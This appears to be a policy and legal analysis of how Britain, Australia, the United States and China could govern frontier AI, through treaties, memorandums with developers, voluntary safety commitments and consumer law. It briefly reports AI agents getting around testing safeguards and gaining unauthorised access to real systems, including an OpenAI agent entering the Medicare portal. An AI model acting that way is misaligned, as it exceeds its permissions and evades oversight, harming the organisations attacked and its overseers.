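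On 30 November Burnham set out four "guardrails" for governments to agree on, and he hopes to put them into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, people should be able to control AI and tell when it is going wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check their work. AI should also do good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute.

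In the same month, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British law. The missing measures include statutory powers to gain access to models, controls on training and internal use, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. They correspond closely to Burnham's guardrails, but the committee was concerned with duties that Parliament could impose.

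The government plans to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require organisations such as essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would help only partly if something like the Medicare incident happened in Britain, because it would not require the developer of an AI agent to report that its agent had attacked one of these organisations. Ministers have promised only to review whether government services should come under the new rules.

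Strict British rules could lead Google to move work to California, and Britain would then lose jobs and some of its influence over the laboratory. Google would have less reason to move if Britain agreed the rules with the United States, which is an argument for waiting. But agreement at the G20 may take years, and British inspectors would still need an Act of Parliament to gain a right of entry. Britain could legislate sooner for incident reporting and access to models, which would cost developers far less than a limit on training and would be unlikely to make them leave.

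### How the United States commits itself

An international limit on frontier training would have little effect without the United States, where most of the developers and data centres are. The president can commit the country in three ways.

| Route | Who approves | Effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty in the American constitutional sense | Two-thirds of the senators present | Direct if the treaty is self-executing; otherwise Congress must legislate |
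| Congressional-executive agreement | Both Houses of Congress, by ordinary legislation | Whatever duties the legislation creates |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Usually none without an existing statute |

All three bind the United States under international law. Governments have used the second for arms control as well as trade. In 1972 both Houses approved an interim agreement with the Soviet Union that limited the number of missile launchers. This route avoids the two-thirds rule, but most bills in the Senate still need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so in practice it may lower the threshold by only seven votes. The route would suit an AI agreement that needed new domestic duties anyway, because Congress could approve the agreement and create the duties in one Act.

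A treaty approved by the Senate might not bind developers. In 2004 the International Court of Justice told the United States to reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom the police had not told about their treaty rights. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. In *Medellín v Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the treaties behind the international ruling were not self-executing and that the president could not turn them into domestic law by himself. A president who ratified the Training Treaty and ordered OpenAI to obey it would probably meet the same objection.

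Agreements made by the president alone have occasionally affected companies. To free American hostages in Iran in January 1981, President Jimmy Carter agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement that July, relying partly on existing statutes and on Congress's long acceptance of similar settlements. Congress has no history of letting presidents use international agreements to license computer use.

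A president can do more under an existing statute. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. An agreement that relied on similar powers could take effect quickly, but the next president could undo the domestic rules just as quickly.

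#### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026 Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of them law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which matters for California and New York because both have their own laws on frontier developers.

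The proposals differ in how much they would regulate a company's internal work. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, but this would not by itself stop the developer from using an unapproved model internally. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. It comes closest of the three to what a treaty on training would need, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

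Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends at the beginning of January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats, who then take control of Congress, are preparing bills on testing and liability, according to a Reuters report summarised by EconoTimes. The president could still veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each House.

If Congress passed a law with a power to stop training, it would change the duties of more developers than a treaty ratified by Britain and Australia could. It would also make an international agreement easier, since the president would already have the means to carry it out.

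### China

China is the other main home state. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services for the public in mainland China. They exempt models that companies develop without offering them to the public, and purely internal models are mostly outside Europe's rules too. But the Chinese government has other ways to intervene. In November 2020 it halted the share sale of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start.

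The State Council, China's cabinet, negotiates treaties, and the standing committee of the national legislature decides whether to ratify important ones. The Communist Party leads both, so the committee would be unlikely to reject a treaty that the Party's leaders wanted.

Other governments have less power over Chinese developers than over American ones. Several Chinese developers release their models' weights for anyone to download. Australia could ban such a company's official service, but it could not recall the copies that Australians had already downloaded.

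## Non-binding agreements between governments and with AI companies

Between March and May 2026, the Australian government announced memorandums on AI with Canada, with the American developer Anthropic and with the United Kingdom. Ministers did not have to show any of them to Parliament first, because none is a treaty. Most of what governments have agreed about frontier AI so far is in memorandums like these or in looser joint declarations.

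### How to tell a treaty from a non-binding text

A text is a treaty if the states that made it intended to create rights or obligations under international law. Lawyers look for that intention mainly in the wording, and British and Australian officials choose their words by almost the same code. Jeremy Hill, a treaty lawyer who advises the Foreign Office, set out the British version at a workshop in Vienna (Hill (2024), in *’Good’ or ‘bad’ practices on the types of provisions*). The Australian version is in DFAT's *Australia’s practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*. Both contain these pairs:

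| In a treaty | In a non-binding text |
|---|---|
| parties | participants |
| agree | decide |
| shall | will |
| rights and obligations | benefits and commitments |
| enter into force | come into effect |
| article | paragraph |

Drafters who want something weaker than "will" can use "intend to". In the US and British governments' memorandum of understanding on technology (White House), the participants "intend to collaborate closely" on building AI infrastructure.

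The final clauses also help distinguish a treaty from a memorandum. A treaty often provides for ratification and sometimes for arbitration, whereas a memorandum usually takes effect on signature and leaves disputes to consultation. Many memorandums also state that they are not binding. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires states to register their treaties with the UN, and a party cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body such as the International Court of Justice. According to the Inner Temple Library, Britain does not register its memorandums or publish them as it does treaties.

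None of these clues is conclusive. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed the minutes of a meeting about a territorial dispute between Qatar and Bahrain. Bahrain's minister later insisted he had never meant to make a binding agreement. The International Court of Justice held in 1994 that the minutes were a treaty anyway, because they recorded commitments the governments had accepted. Qatar had registered them six months late, but the Court did not think that mattered. A government that wants an AI declaration to stay political would be wise to say so in the text.

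Titles can also mislead. Hill warns that some states use "memorandum of understanding" for binding instruments as well. The UN's International Law Commission is drafting guidance on non-binding texts, which it calls "agreements", a word that British and Australian officials reserve for treaties. Its draft definition covers written agreements between states or international organisations that create no rights or obligations under international law. According to Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, the drafters deliberately left out private entities, so a memorandum between a government and an AI developer falls outside the project.

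Fife also notes that a non-binding text can have legal consequences. Some of the Commission's members pointed out that such a text can help a court interpret a treaty. For example, if the parties to the invented Training Treaty issued a non-binding joint statement on what counts as a serious incident, a tribunal might well adopt their definition.

### Choosing the form that Parliament does not examine

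Non-binding texts suit everyday government business because officials can sign them without waiting for ratification, change them easily and keep them confidential if necessary. In a Lords debate in May 2022, a former ambassador called such documents "the currency of daily diplomatic exchange" and gave as examples troops visiting for an exercise and the privileges of diplomatic premises (Hansard's *Working Practices (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate* (2022)). No parliament could usefully examine them all, and the former ambassador did not think that the Lords committee on treaties would ever want to.

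Ministers can also use non-binding agreements for important matters. The committee's September 2025 report found that Parliament's right to examine an agreement depends on its form, not its substance. Lord Goldsmith, who chaired the committee until January 2026, told peers in March 2026 that the Home Office frequently used non-binding arrangements to return migrants to other countries, and that Parliament had also not examined the important understandings on tariffs with the United States. Lord Hannay said that the government could avoid CRAG in this way and frequently did. Westminster Brief reported that he wanted ministers to publish their criteria for deciding whether CRAG applies.

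The committee's best example is the asylum arrangement with Rwanda, which began in April 2022 as a memorandum. The committee objected that a text that affected people's rights so seriously should have been a treaty with enforceable safeguards (WiredGov's *Lords Committee expresses significant concerns about UK-Rwanda asylum arrangement* (2022)). A clause in the memorandum, which Hill quotes as a model of clear drafting, expressly barred individuals from enforcing it in any court. Parliament got its 21 sitting days of scrutiny only when the government replaced the memorandum with a treaty in December 2023.

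The government replied in writing that it would treat a non-binding instrument like any other significant policy commitment and give Parliament "appropriate and timely information". Lord German, a Liberal Democrat, answered that information is not scrutiny. In the March debate, Baroness Chapman, the Foreign Office minister, defended the instruments as "an incredibly useful diplomatic tool" that contained nothing particularly contentious and no new policy. She added that ministers often announce them in written statements, and that a committee could sift through them if Parliament really wanted it to (Hansard's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate* (2026)).

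Her description probably fits most of these texts, but not the Rwanda memorandum, which was new and contentious. No one can check it, because the government does not know how many such instruments it has. Chapman admitted she did not know how many she had signed herself, and thought finding the total might take too long. According to a 2024 notice on WiredGov, a Commons committee had asked for a public register of all of them. With a register, a committee could ignore the hundreds of routine texts and call in the few that mattered. This would only slightly reduce the speed that ministers value.

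Australia treats these instruments in much the same way. DFAT describes them as political commitments of "less-than-treaty status", to which the treaty-making process does not apply. A department that wants to sign one with a foreign government must first send the draft to DFAT's treaty lawyers, who mainly check that it contains no treaty language. This protects the government from binding itself by accident but does not inform Parliament. The treaties committee, JSCOT, sees the text only if a minister or either House refers it. The department keeps the signed original, and DFAT's treaty lawyers keep no collection of these instruments.

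The Commonwealth is stricter with the states. Under a federal Act of 2020, they must notify the Foreign Minister of their arrangements with foreign governments, binding or not, and many appear on a public register. The minister can also cancel an arrangement, and in April 2021 cancelled two that Victoria had made with China under the Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The Commonwealth could adopt the same reporting rule for its own memorandums without giving up any power to sign them.

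The differences between CRAG and JSCOT matter very little for a non-binding AI agreement, because in both countries a minister can sign it and then decide how much to tell parliament.

### Australia's memorandums with Canada and Britain

The Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) is between two industry departments and was signed by officials. Cooperation between the countries' AI safety institutes "may include" exchanging information about risks and evaluations, joint research and swapping staff. The firmest terms are administrative. Each side will name the officials in charge within 30 days, and the two will write a workplan within 180 days, a deadline that fell no later than 1 September 2026.

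If Canada had missed that deadline, Australia could only have complained, because under paragraph 11 the participants will settle disputes by consultation and will not take them to any court or tribunal. Paragraph 12 rules out any legally binding rights or obligations. Either side is therefore supposed to give six months' notice before leaving, but would break no law by leaving without it. DFAT's model memorandum contains nearly identical clauses on all these points, so they reflect standard Australian practice rather than special caution about AI.

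The memorandum also does not require either country to spend money, and it does not authorise them to share classified information. The second restriction could be important if one institute discovered how to make a model help with a biological weapon. Its government might classify the details, and the institutes would then need a separate arrangement before they could discuss them.

The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) is a web page that summarises the memorandum with Britain instead of reproducing its text. According to the summary, the two countries aim to share information on AI capabilities and testing, carry out joint research and support an international network of government institutes that evaluate AI. The page calls the memorandum an "agreement", a word that DFAT tells officials to keep for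 treaties. That is harmless on a web page, but it is a reason to ask for the signed text before deciding what a government has promised.

Neither memorandum requires anything of developers. An institute can share only what it knows, much of which depends on what developers choose to show it. Governments have therefore signed memorandums with developers as well.

### What the developers have signed

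Britain has memorandums with three frontier developers, and Australia has one with Anthropic.

| Memorandum | Main term on safety | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | Continue research with the AI Security Institute on capabilities and security risks | None stated |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | Collaborate on understanding and reducing risks, which "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information | None stated |
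| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Give the AI Security Institute priority technical access to frontier models | 36 months |
| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | Technical exchanges with safety institutes on capabilities and risks | None stated |

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about using AI in public services and helping the economy, with one paragraph on security research. The government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is even vaguer. Under it, OpenAI and the government "may" expand their existing safety work, and will look for ways to build data centres and use AI in government.

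Google DeepMind promised the most. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), it promised the AI Security Institute "priority technical access", and the institute could tell if it did not receive it. But the text does not define the phrase, so the company could give access a month before release or on the day of release, and could leave out models that it uses only internally. On the same day, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a separate memorandum between the company and the institute on safety research.

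Sir Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed the memorandum for the London-based company, but the document names the other party as Google LLC of Mountain View, California. If Britain wanted a binding version, it would probably need both Google DeepMind and its American parent to sign, since the parent controls most of the computing power.

All three British texts are expressly voluntary and not legally binding. The Australian one, published by the Australian Government (2026), is "a statement of intent" that "is not intended to have legal effect". Its most definite promise is that Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's expectations for data centres, which have little to do with frontier risks. The company gets no preference in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions.

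Anthropic described the Australian memorandum in stronger terms than the text supports. The company called working with Australia's AI Safety Institute "a commitment" and announced that it would share its findings on emerging risks and take part in joint safety evaluations. The signed text mentions only technical exchanges and collaborations. Anthropic may well do everything it announced, but a minister who wanted to hold it to joint evaluations would have to cite the statement on its website rather than the memorandum.

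The memorandum also has no term on reporting incidents. If an Anthropic agent had got into the Medicare portal in June 2026, as OpenAI's did, the memorandum would not have required Anthropic to tell the government within 83 days, or at all.

Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* said that the British memorandum with OpenAI "doesn't tie anyone down", including the government, which remained free to buy from Anthropic. It also suggested that regulators might go easier on OpenAI if they came to depend on its tools. The worry is reasonable, because these memorandums combine safety research with something close to sales discussions. A year after signing its memorandum with Anthropic, Britain's technology department had chosen the company to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for jobseekers. There is no sign that the memorandum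 won Anthropic the job, and its terms leave procurement decisions open. But the same department sponsors the AI Security Institute, which tests Anthropic's models, so it has an interest both in the assistant succeeding and in the models being tested critically.

The memorandums give governments access that no British or Australian statute yet requires. Anthropic argues that early access has helped safety institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan form an independent view of where AI is heading. That is plausible, since outsiders can learn far more from testing a model than from reading about it. However, a developer can end the access whenever it wants, and would have most reason to do so after a frightening test result.

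### Could an agreement with a company bind it?

An agreement between a government and a company is not a treaty, however formal it is. The leading case concerns a new oil concession that Iran granted in 1933 to what later became the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, after Britain had taken a dispute about the company to the League of Nations. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, Britain sued in the International Court of Justice. Iran had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for disputes about certain treaties, so Britain argued that the concession was both a contract and a treaty, because the two governments had settled their earlier dispute through it.

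The judges disagreed, holding that the concession was merely a contract between a government and a foreign company. Britain was not a party to it and had no rights under it against Iran. On 22 July 1952 the Court ruled by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction, and its British president, Sir Arnold McNair, voted with the majority (International Court of Justice's *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case (Preliminary Objection)* (1952)).

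By the same reasoning, Australia's memorandum with Anthropic would not be a treaty even if both sides had wanted it to be binding, and the United States could not enforce it on Anthropic's behalf. But the Iranian concession was a binding contract between the company and the Iranian government, and it provided for arbitration. A government could also make a binding contract with an AI developer.

Under English law, a contract needs reasonably definite terms and an intention to be legally bound, and each side must normally give something in return for the other's promise. Courts presume that businesses intend their agreements to be binding, but the parties can rule this out. In 1913 an English paper manufacturer and its American distributor wrote that their arrangement was not a legal agreement and that no court in either country should have jurisdiction over it. After they fell out, the House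 of Lords held in *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925) that the arrangement was not a contract, but that each order the manufacturer had accepted under it was.

The memorandums with AI developers would fail this test for the same reason, since each disclaims legal effect. Most would fail even without the disclaimer, because a promise to "explore" something is too vague to enforce. Google's promise of priority access comes closest to being enforceable, but a court would have to guess which models it covered, and it isn't obvious what the government gave in exchange.

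A later purchase can create a binding contract, as the distributor's orders did. Suppose a department buys an AI assistant and the contract requires the developer to let the AI Security Institute test each new model for 30 days before it goes into the service. If the developer refuses, the department can end the contract or sue. A financial loss from a missed test would be hard to prove, so the contract should state what the developer must pay or forfeit.

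British ministers can generally make such contracts under the Crown's ordinary powers, as long as Parliament has voted the money. Australian ministers have less freedom. In *Williams v Commonwealth* (2012), the High Court held that the federal executive needed legislation to contract with and pay a religious organisation that supplied a chaplain to a state school. A department could buy software for its own work without such legislation, but a scheme that paid developers to follow safety rules might well need an Act.

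Contracts give a government limited control over frontier developers because they bind only companies that want its business, and only until the contract ends. A developer might accept strict testing to win a public service contract worth millions, but it would probably drop the contract if keeping it meant giving up a training run worth billions.

### Declarations by leaders and ministers

Political declarations are less specific than memorandums but involve more governments. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that addressing the risks of frontier AI required international cooperation. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU issued another declaration, on AI safety, innovation and inclusion, and a group of companies published their own safety commitments.

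In April 2024 the American and British governments signed a memorandum to jointly develop tests for the most advanced AI models. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* presented this as "following through on commitments" made at the Bletchley meeting. Neither declaration required any developer to submit to the tests.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders' call of September 2026 published by the President of the Republic of Finland, was blunter. It said that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The signatories wanted mandatory testing before release, involving independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that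 could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reached certain capability levels.

Anthony Albanese signed for Australia, alongside the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and other countries. The published list has 20 countries and the European Commission, rather than the 21 countries counted in press reports, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed as of 22 September, though the text remained open to other leaders. The United States and China are the two main home states of frontier developers, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, and Mistral is based in France.

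The leaders who signed did not promise much. They asked companies to adopt "mandatory" tests, but tests are mandatory only if someone with authority requires them, and the leaders did not undertake to pass any laws. Seven weeks later, Albanese announced a plan for a regulator and compulsory independent assessments. The call may have contributed, since he could hardly oppose mandatory tests in Australia after asking for them internationally, but the Medicare incident was probably the bigger reason.

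#### The Manchester Compact

Britain's own proposal is the four guardrails that Andy Burnham announced in November, which cover human control, openness, independent checks and beneficial use. In September, he had told reporters that Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker" on AI (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). According to the Prime Minister's Office, the AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered other countries the institute's help.

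Like the September call, the guardrails cover incidents and independent evaluation, but they leave out the call's mandatory testing before release and its institution to verify that countries comply. The announcement leaves open whether the compact would be a treaty. G20 agreements are nearly always political, and if this one is too, Burnham will not have to lay it before Parliament under CRAG and Albanese will not have to send it to JSCOT.

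American support is doubtful. President Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but has called warnings that it threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX". Burnham's first guardrail is based on roughly that kind of warning, because he fears that AI could soon improve itself in ways people cannot control. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, so it does not object to such texts on principle, but in July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and may prefer to build on that. Because the G20 works by consensus, Britain would need both countries' agreement, and to get it Britain might have to reduce the guardrails to principles that every developer could already claim to follow.

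A weak text signed by both the United States and China could still be useful if it included a common format for reporting incidents, because officials in the two countries would then at least receive comparable facts. Without those signatures, even a strong text would leave most frontier training uncovered, as the September call does.

### Do non-binding promises work?

Supporters of non-binding agreements argue that governments promise more when they are not afraid of being in breach. Environmental policy provides some evidence for this. In 1987 the countries around the North Sea made a non-binding declaration that they would roughly halve the nutrients they let into vulnerable waters by 1995. Most of them met this target for phosphorus but missed it for nitrogen. A treaty might have set an easier target that every country met, but reduced pollution less.

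Non-binding standards can also turn into law. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and banking supervisors, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. The agreement had no legal force, yet more than 100 countries eventually wrote it into their own rules. Supporters of AI standards hope these will become law in a similar way. The institutes' work on shared testing methods is a sensible start, because a test has to be workable before legislators can require it.

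The comparison makes AI agreements look stronger than they are, however. Banking supervisors already had power over banks, so once they agreed on a number, they could impose it in their own countries. The heads of the British and Australian AI institutes have no such power over developers. Even if they agreed on the best test for a dangerous model, they would still need the developer's permission to run it.

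The main drawback for the other participants is the lack of a remedy. A state that breaks a treaty owes reparation and may face countermeasures, while one that ignores a memorandum risks only its reputation and other countries' willingness to cooperate with it. That risk may be enough to keep governments sharing research, since each side gains by continuing. It is much less likely to restrain a government that could gain a military or economic lead by letting its developers train models in secret.

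Ministers may also use a non-binding text as a reason to delay a law. Britain has postponed its AI bill while it seeks international principles, and Parliament has no right to vote on those principles if they are not in a treaty. Both governments could reduce this risk by publishing each AI memorandum in full and reporting every year on what the participants have done under it. MPs would then know, for example, which models Google had let the AI Security Institute test, and how long before release.

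## Whether a company's own safety commitments bind it

On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and Zhipu in China. Four more had joined by February 2025: the chip maker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai (MLex (2025)). DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed.

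### What the companies promised at Seoul

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (full text in AGORA, 2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, and explain how the company would test whether a model had reached one and what it would do if so.

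Under the commitments, a company's thresholds also "should align with relevant international agreements" that its home government has joined. If the United States joined the hypothetical Training Treaty, American companies that signed the commitments would already have promised to take it into account.

Nothing in the text makes these commitments enforceable. The companies called them voluntary, named no one to judge compliance, and set no penalty for breaking them. They promised to be "accountable", mainly by assigning responsibilities to their own staff. They also kept the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they publicly explained why. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who led an international report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI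 firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

Developers have since made more promises of this kind. In September 2026 six of them signed a White House pledge on audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December several agreed to ten principles drafted after a meeting with King Charles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

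### How well they have kept their promises

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows that 12 of the 20 signatories had published one by early 2025. IBM had only summarised its existing policies, and Samsung's document was about AI on its devices. The total was still 12 in September 2026. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on safety.

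Publishing a framework is easy, because a company can write a vague one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unfair comparison with nuclear power doesn't fully explain the low scores. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, which makes it hard to show later that they broke a promise.

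These scores measure what companies wrote, and there is much less evidence about what they did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside checks on compliance were still limited, partly because there are no standard external audits. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic and Meta had substantially implemented their frameworks, but for Anthropic it relied on the company's own answer to a survey.

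AI companies' record on earlier pledges gives some idea of how well they will keep their safety commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, used public evidence to score 16 companies on pledges they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%. The scores could understate compliance, because some companies may have had good security that they did not describe in public.

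Companies also change their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of the significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. For 64% of significant changes, a reader could not have learned what had changed from the developer's own account of the revision, although in about half of those cases the account did mention the general kind of commitment involved. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did much of the coding, and Zhu, who had written the coding rules, settled the disputed cases. The tendency to weaken commitments is more certain, since it remained when Zhu left out any one developer.

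#### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under that version, the company would temporarily stop training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the safety measures they needed. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this the policy's most significant update yet. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new version turned several of the company's commitments, including one to consider pausing, into recommendations for the industry that Anthropic did not promise to follow alone.

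Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors continued (gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026)). In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee added that the company had always been able to revise the policy and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

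The competition argument is serious because a careful developer that stopped alone might only let a careless one take the lead. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the developer. The Seoul promise not to develop a dangerous model also had no exception for what rivals were doing. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text let companies change their approach if they gave public reasons, as Anthropic did. It is debatable whether that covers dropping a promise to stop, and nobody has the authority to decide.

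The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Anthropic's revision is better documented. Zhu counted 86 significant changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0, of which 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment and four strengthened one. The other 26 were additions.

### How France bound itself by speaking

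A state can sometimes create a legal obligation just by making a public promise. In 1973 Australia asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France refused to take part in the case, but in 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and his ministers announced that France would hold no more atmospheric tests after that summer's series.

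In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v France)*, decided on 20 December 1974, the Court held that these announcements bound France. Australia had therefore got what it asked for, and the judges found by nine votes to six that they had nothing left to decide. The promise was binding because the French government had made it publicly and intended to be bound, even though France had received nothing in return and Australia had never accepted it as sufficient.

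The Court reads such promises narrowly. France resumed testing in 1995, but underground. New Zealand tried to reopen a parallel case and failed because the 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests. Mali's president had said in an interview that he would accept a commission's ruling on the border with Burkina Faso even if the line ran through his capital. In 1986 judges of the Court refused to hold Mali to this remark because they did not think he had meant to create a legal obligation.

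A British or Australian prime minister could in principle bind the country in this way. Neither CRAG nor the usual JSCOT process would apply, because there would be no treaty to ratify. But a promise to "work towards" safe AI would almost certainly be too vague to bind the country, and other governments would be unwise to rely on a speech when they could ask for a treaty.

The rule does not extend to companies. Suppose a developer's chief executive announces at a summit that the company will stop training any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. International law gives the announcement no legal force, even if it is as sincere and public as Giscard d'Estaing's. Anyone who wants a court to enforce it needs a basis in domestic law.

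### Possible legal grounds against a developer

The table lists who might be able to take the developer to court if it later finds that a model in training can help with a biological weapon and continues training it.

| Legal basis | Who can sue | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party, or sometimes a person the contract was meant to benefit | A definite promise, meant to be binding, usually with something given in return |
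| Australian consumer law | The regulator; anyone seeking an injunction; people who lost money | Conduct likely to mislead; for a promise, no reasonable grounds for making it |
| British consumer law | The Competition and Markets Authority and other enforcers; some consumers | A misleading practice likely to affect a consumer's decision |
| American consumer law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC); states; some consumers under state law | An important claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers |
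| American investor protection law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); investors | An important false statement; in fraud cases, intent or recklessness; for investors, usually a loss |
| Undertaking to an attorney general | The attorney general who obtained it | A breach of its terms |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The state's attorney general | A breach of the Act, including a failure to follow the company's published framework |

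#### Contract

A promise to the whole world can be a contract. In the 1890s the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised a reward of £100 for anyone who used its product as directed and still caught influenza. Mrs Carlill did both, and the Court of Appeal ruled that the company had to pay, in a decision reported in 1893. The advertisement described exactly what a customer had to do, and the company claimed to have put £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious.

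The Seoul commitments are expressly voluntary and do not require the public to do anything in return, so they would fail this test. A developer could write a promise that passed, for example by offering ten million dollars to the first person to prove that the developer had trained a model past a stated threshold without the promised safeguards. It could also put a safety promise in its contracts with customers, as with the government purchases described earlier.

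Developers could instead contract with each other. If five companies each agreed to pause on condition that the others did, each would have given something in return and could sue a company that broke the agreement. Such a contract would also answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. But competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking competition law, so they would probably want government approval first. In Australia, the competition regulator can authorise such agreements if the public benefit is large enough.

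#### Misleading customers

Consumer law lets regulators act against false claims even when there is no contract. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law bans misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce, whether or not the company meant to mislead. A promise about the future counts as misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for making it, and the company must produce some evidence that it had such grounds. In 2023 an Australian court ordered two Meta subsidiaries to pay a total of 20 million Australian dollars. They had promoted an app as a way to protect users' data without properly disclosing that Meta would use the data commercially.

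British law focuses on whether a misleading claim would affect an average consumer's decision, such as whether to buy a subscription. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. The authority could fairly easily show that parents care whether a chatbot is safe for children, but it would be harder to show that subscribers chose a chatbot because of its maker's policy on biological weapons.

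In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims under a statute that does not let private individuals sue. In 2012 it settled a complaint that Facebook had broken its privacy promises, and the settlement required the company to accept a formal order. The order made those promises much more expensive to break, and in 2019 Facebook had to pay $5 billion for violating it.

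State law can go further. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike under California law over its public claims about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that it had a constitutional right to take part in a political debate. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the claims could count as commercial speech, which the state may regulate if it is false, and Nike later settled. A developer's claims about its safety practices might also count as commercial speech. California voters have since limited such lawsuits to people who have lost money or property, so an activist could not bring the same case today.

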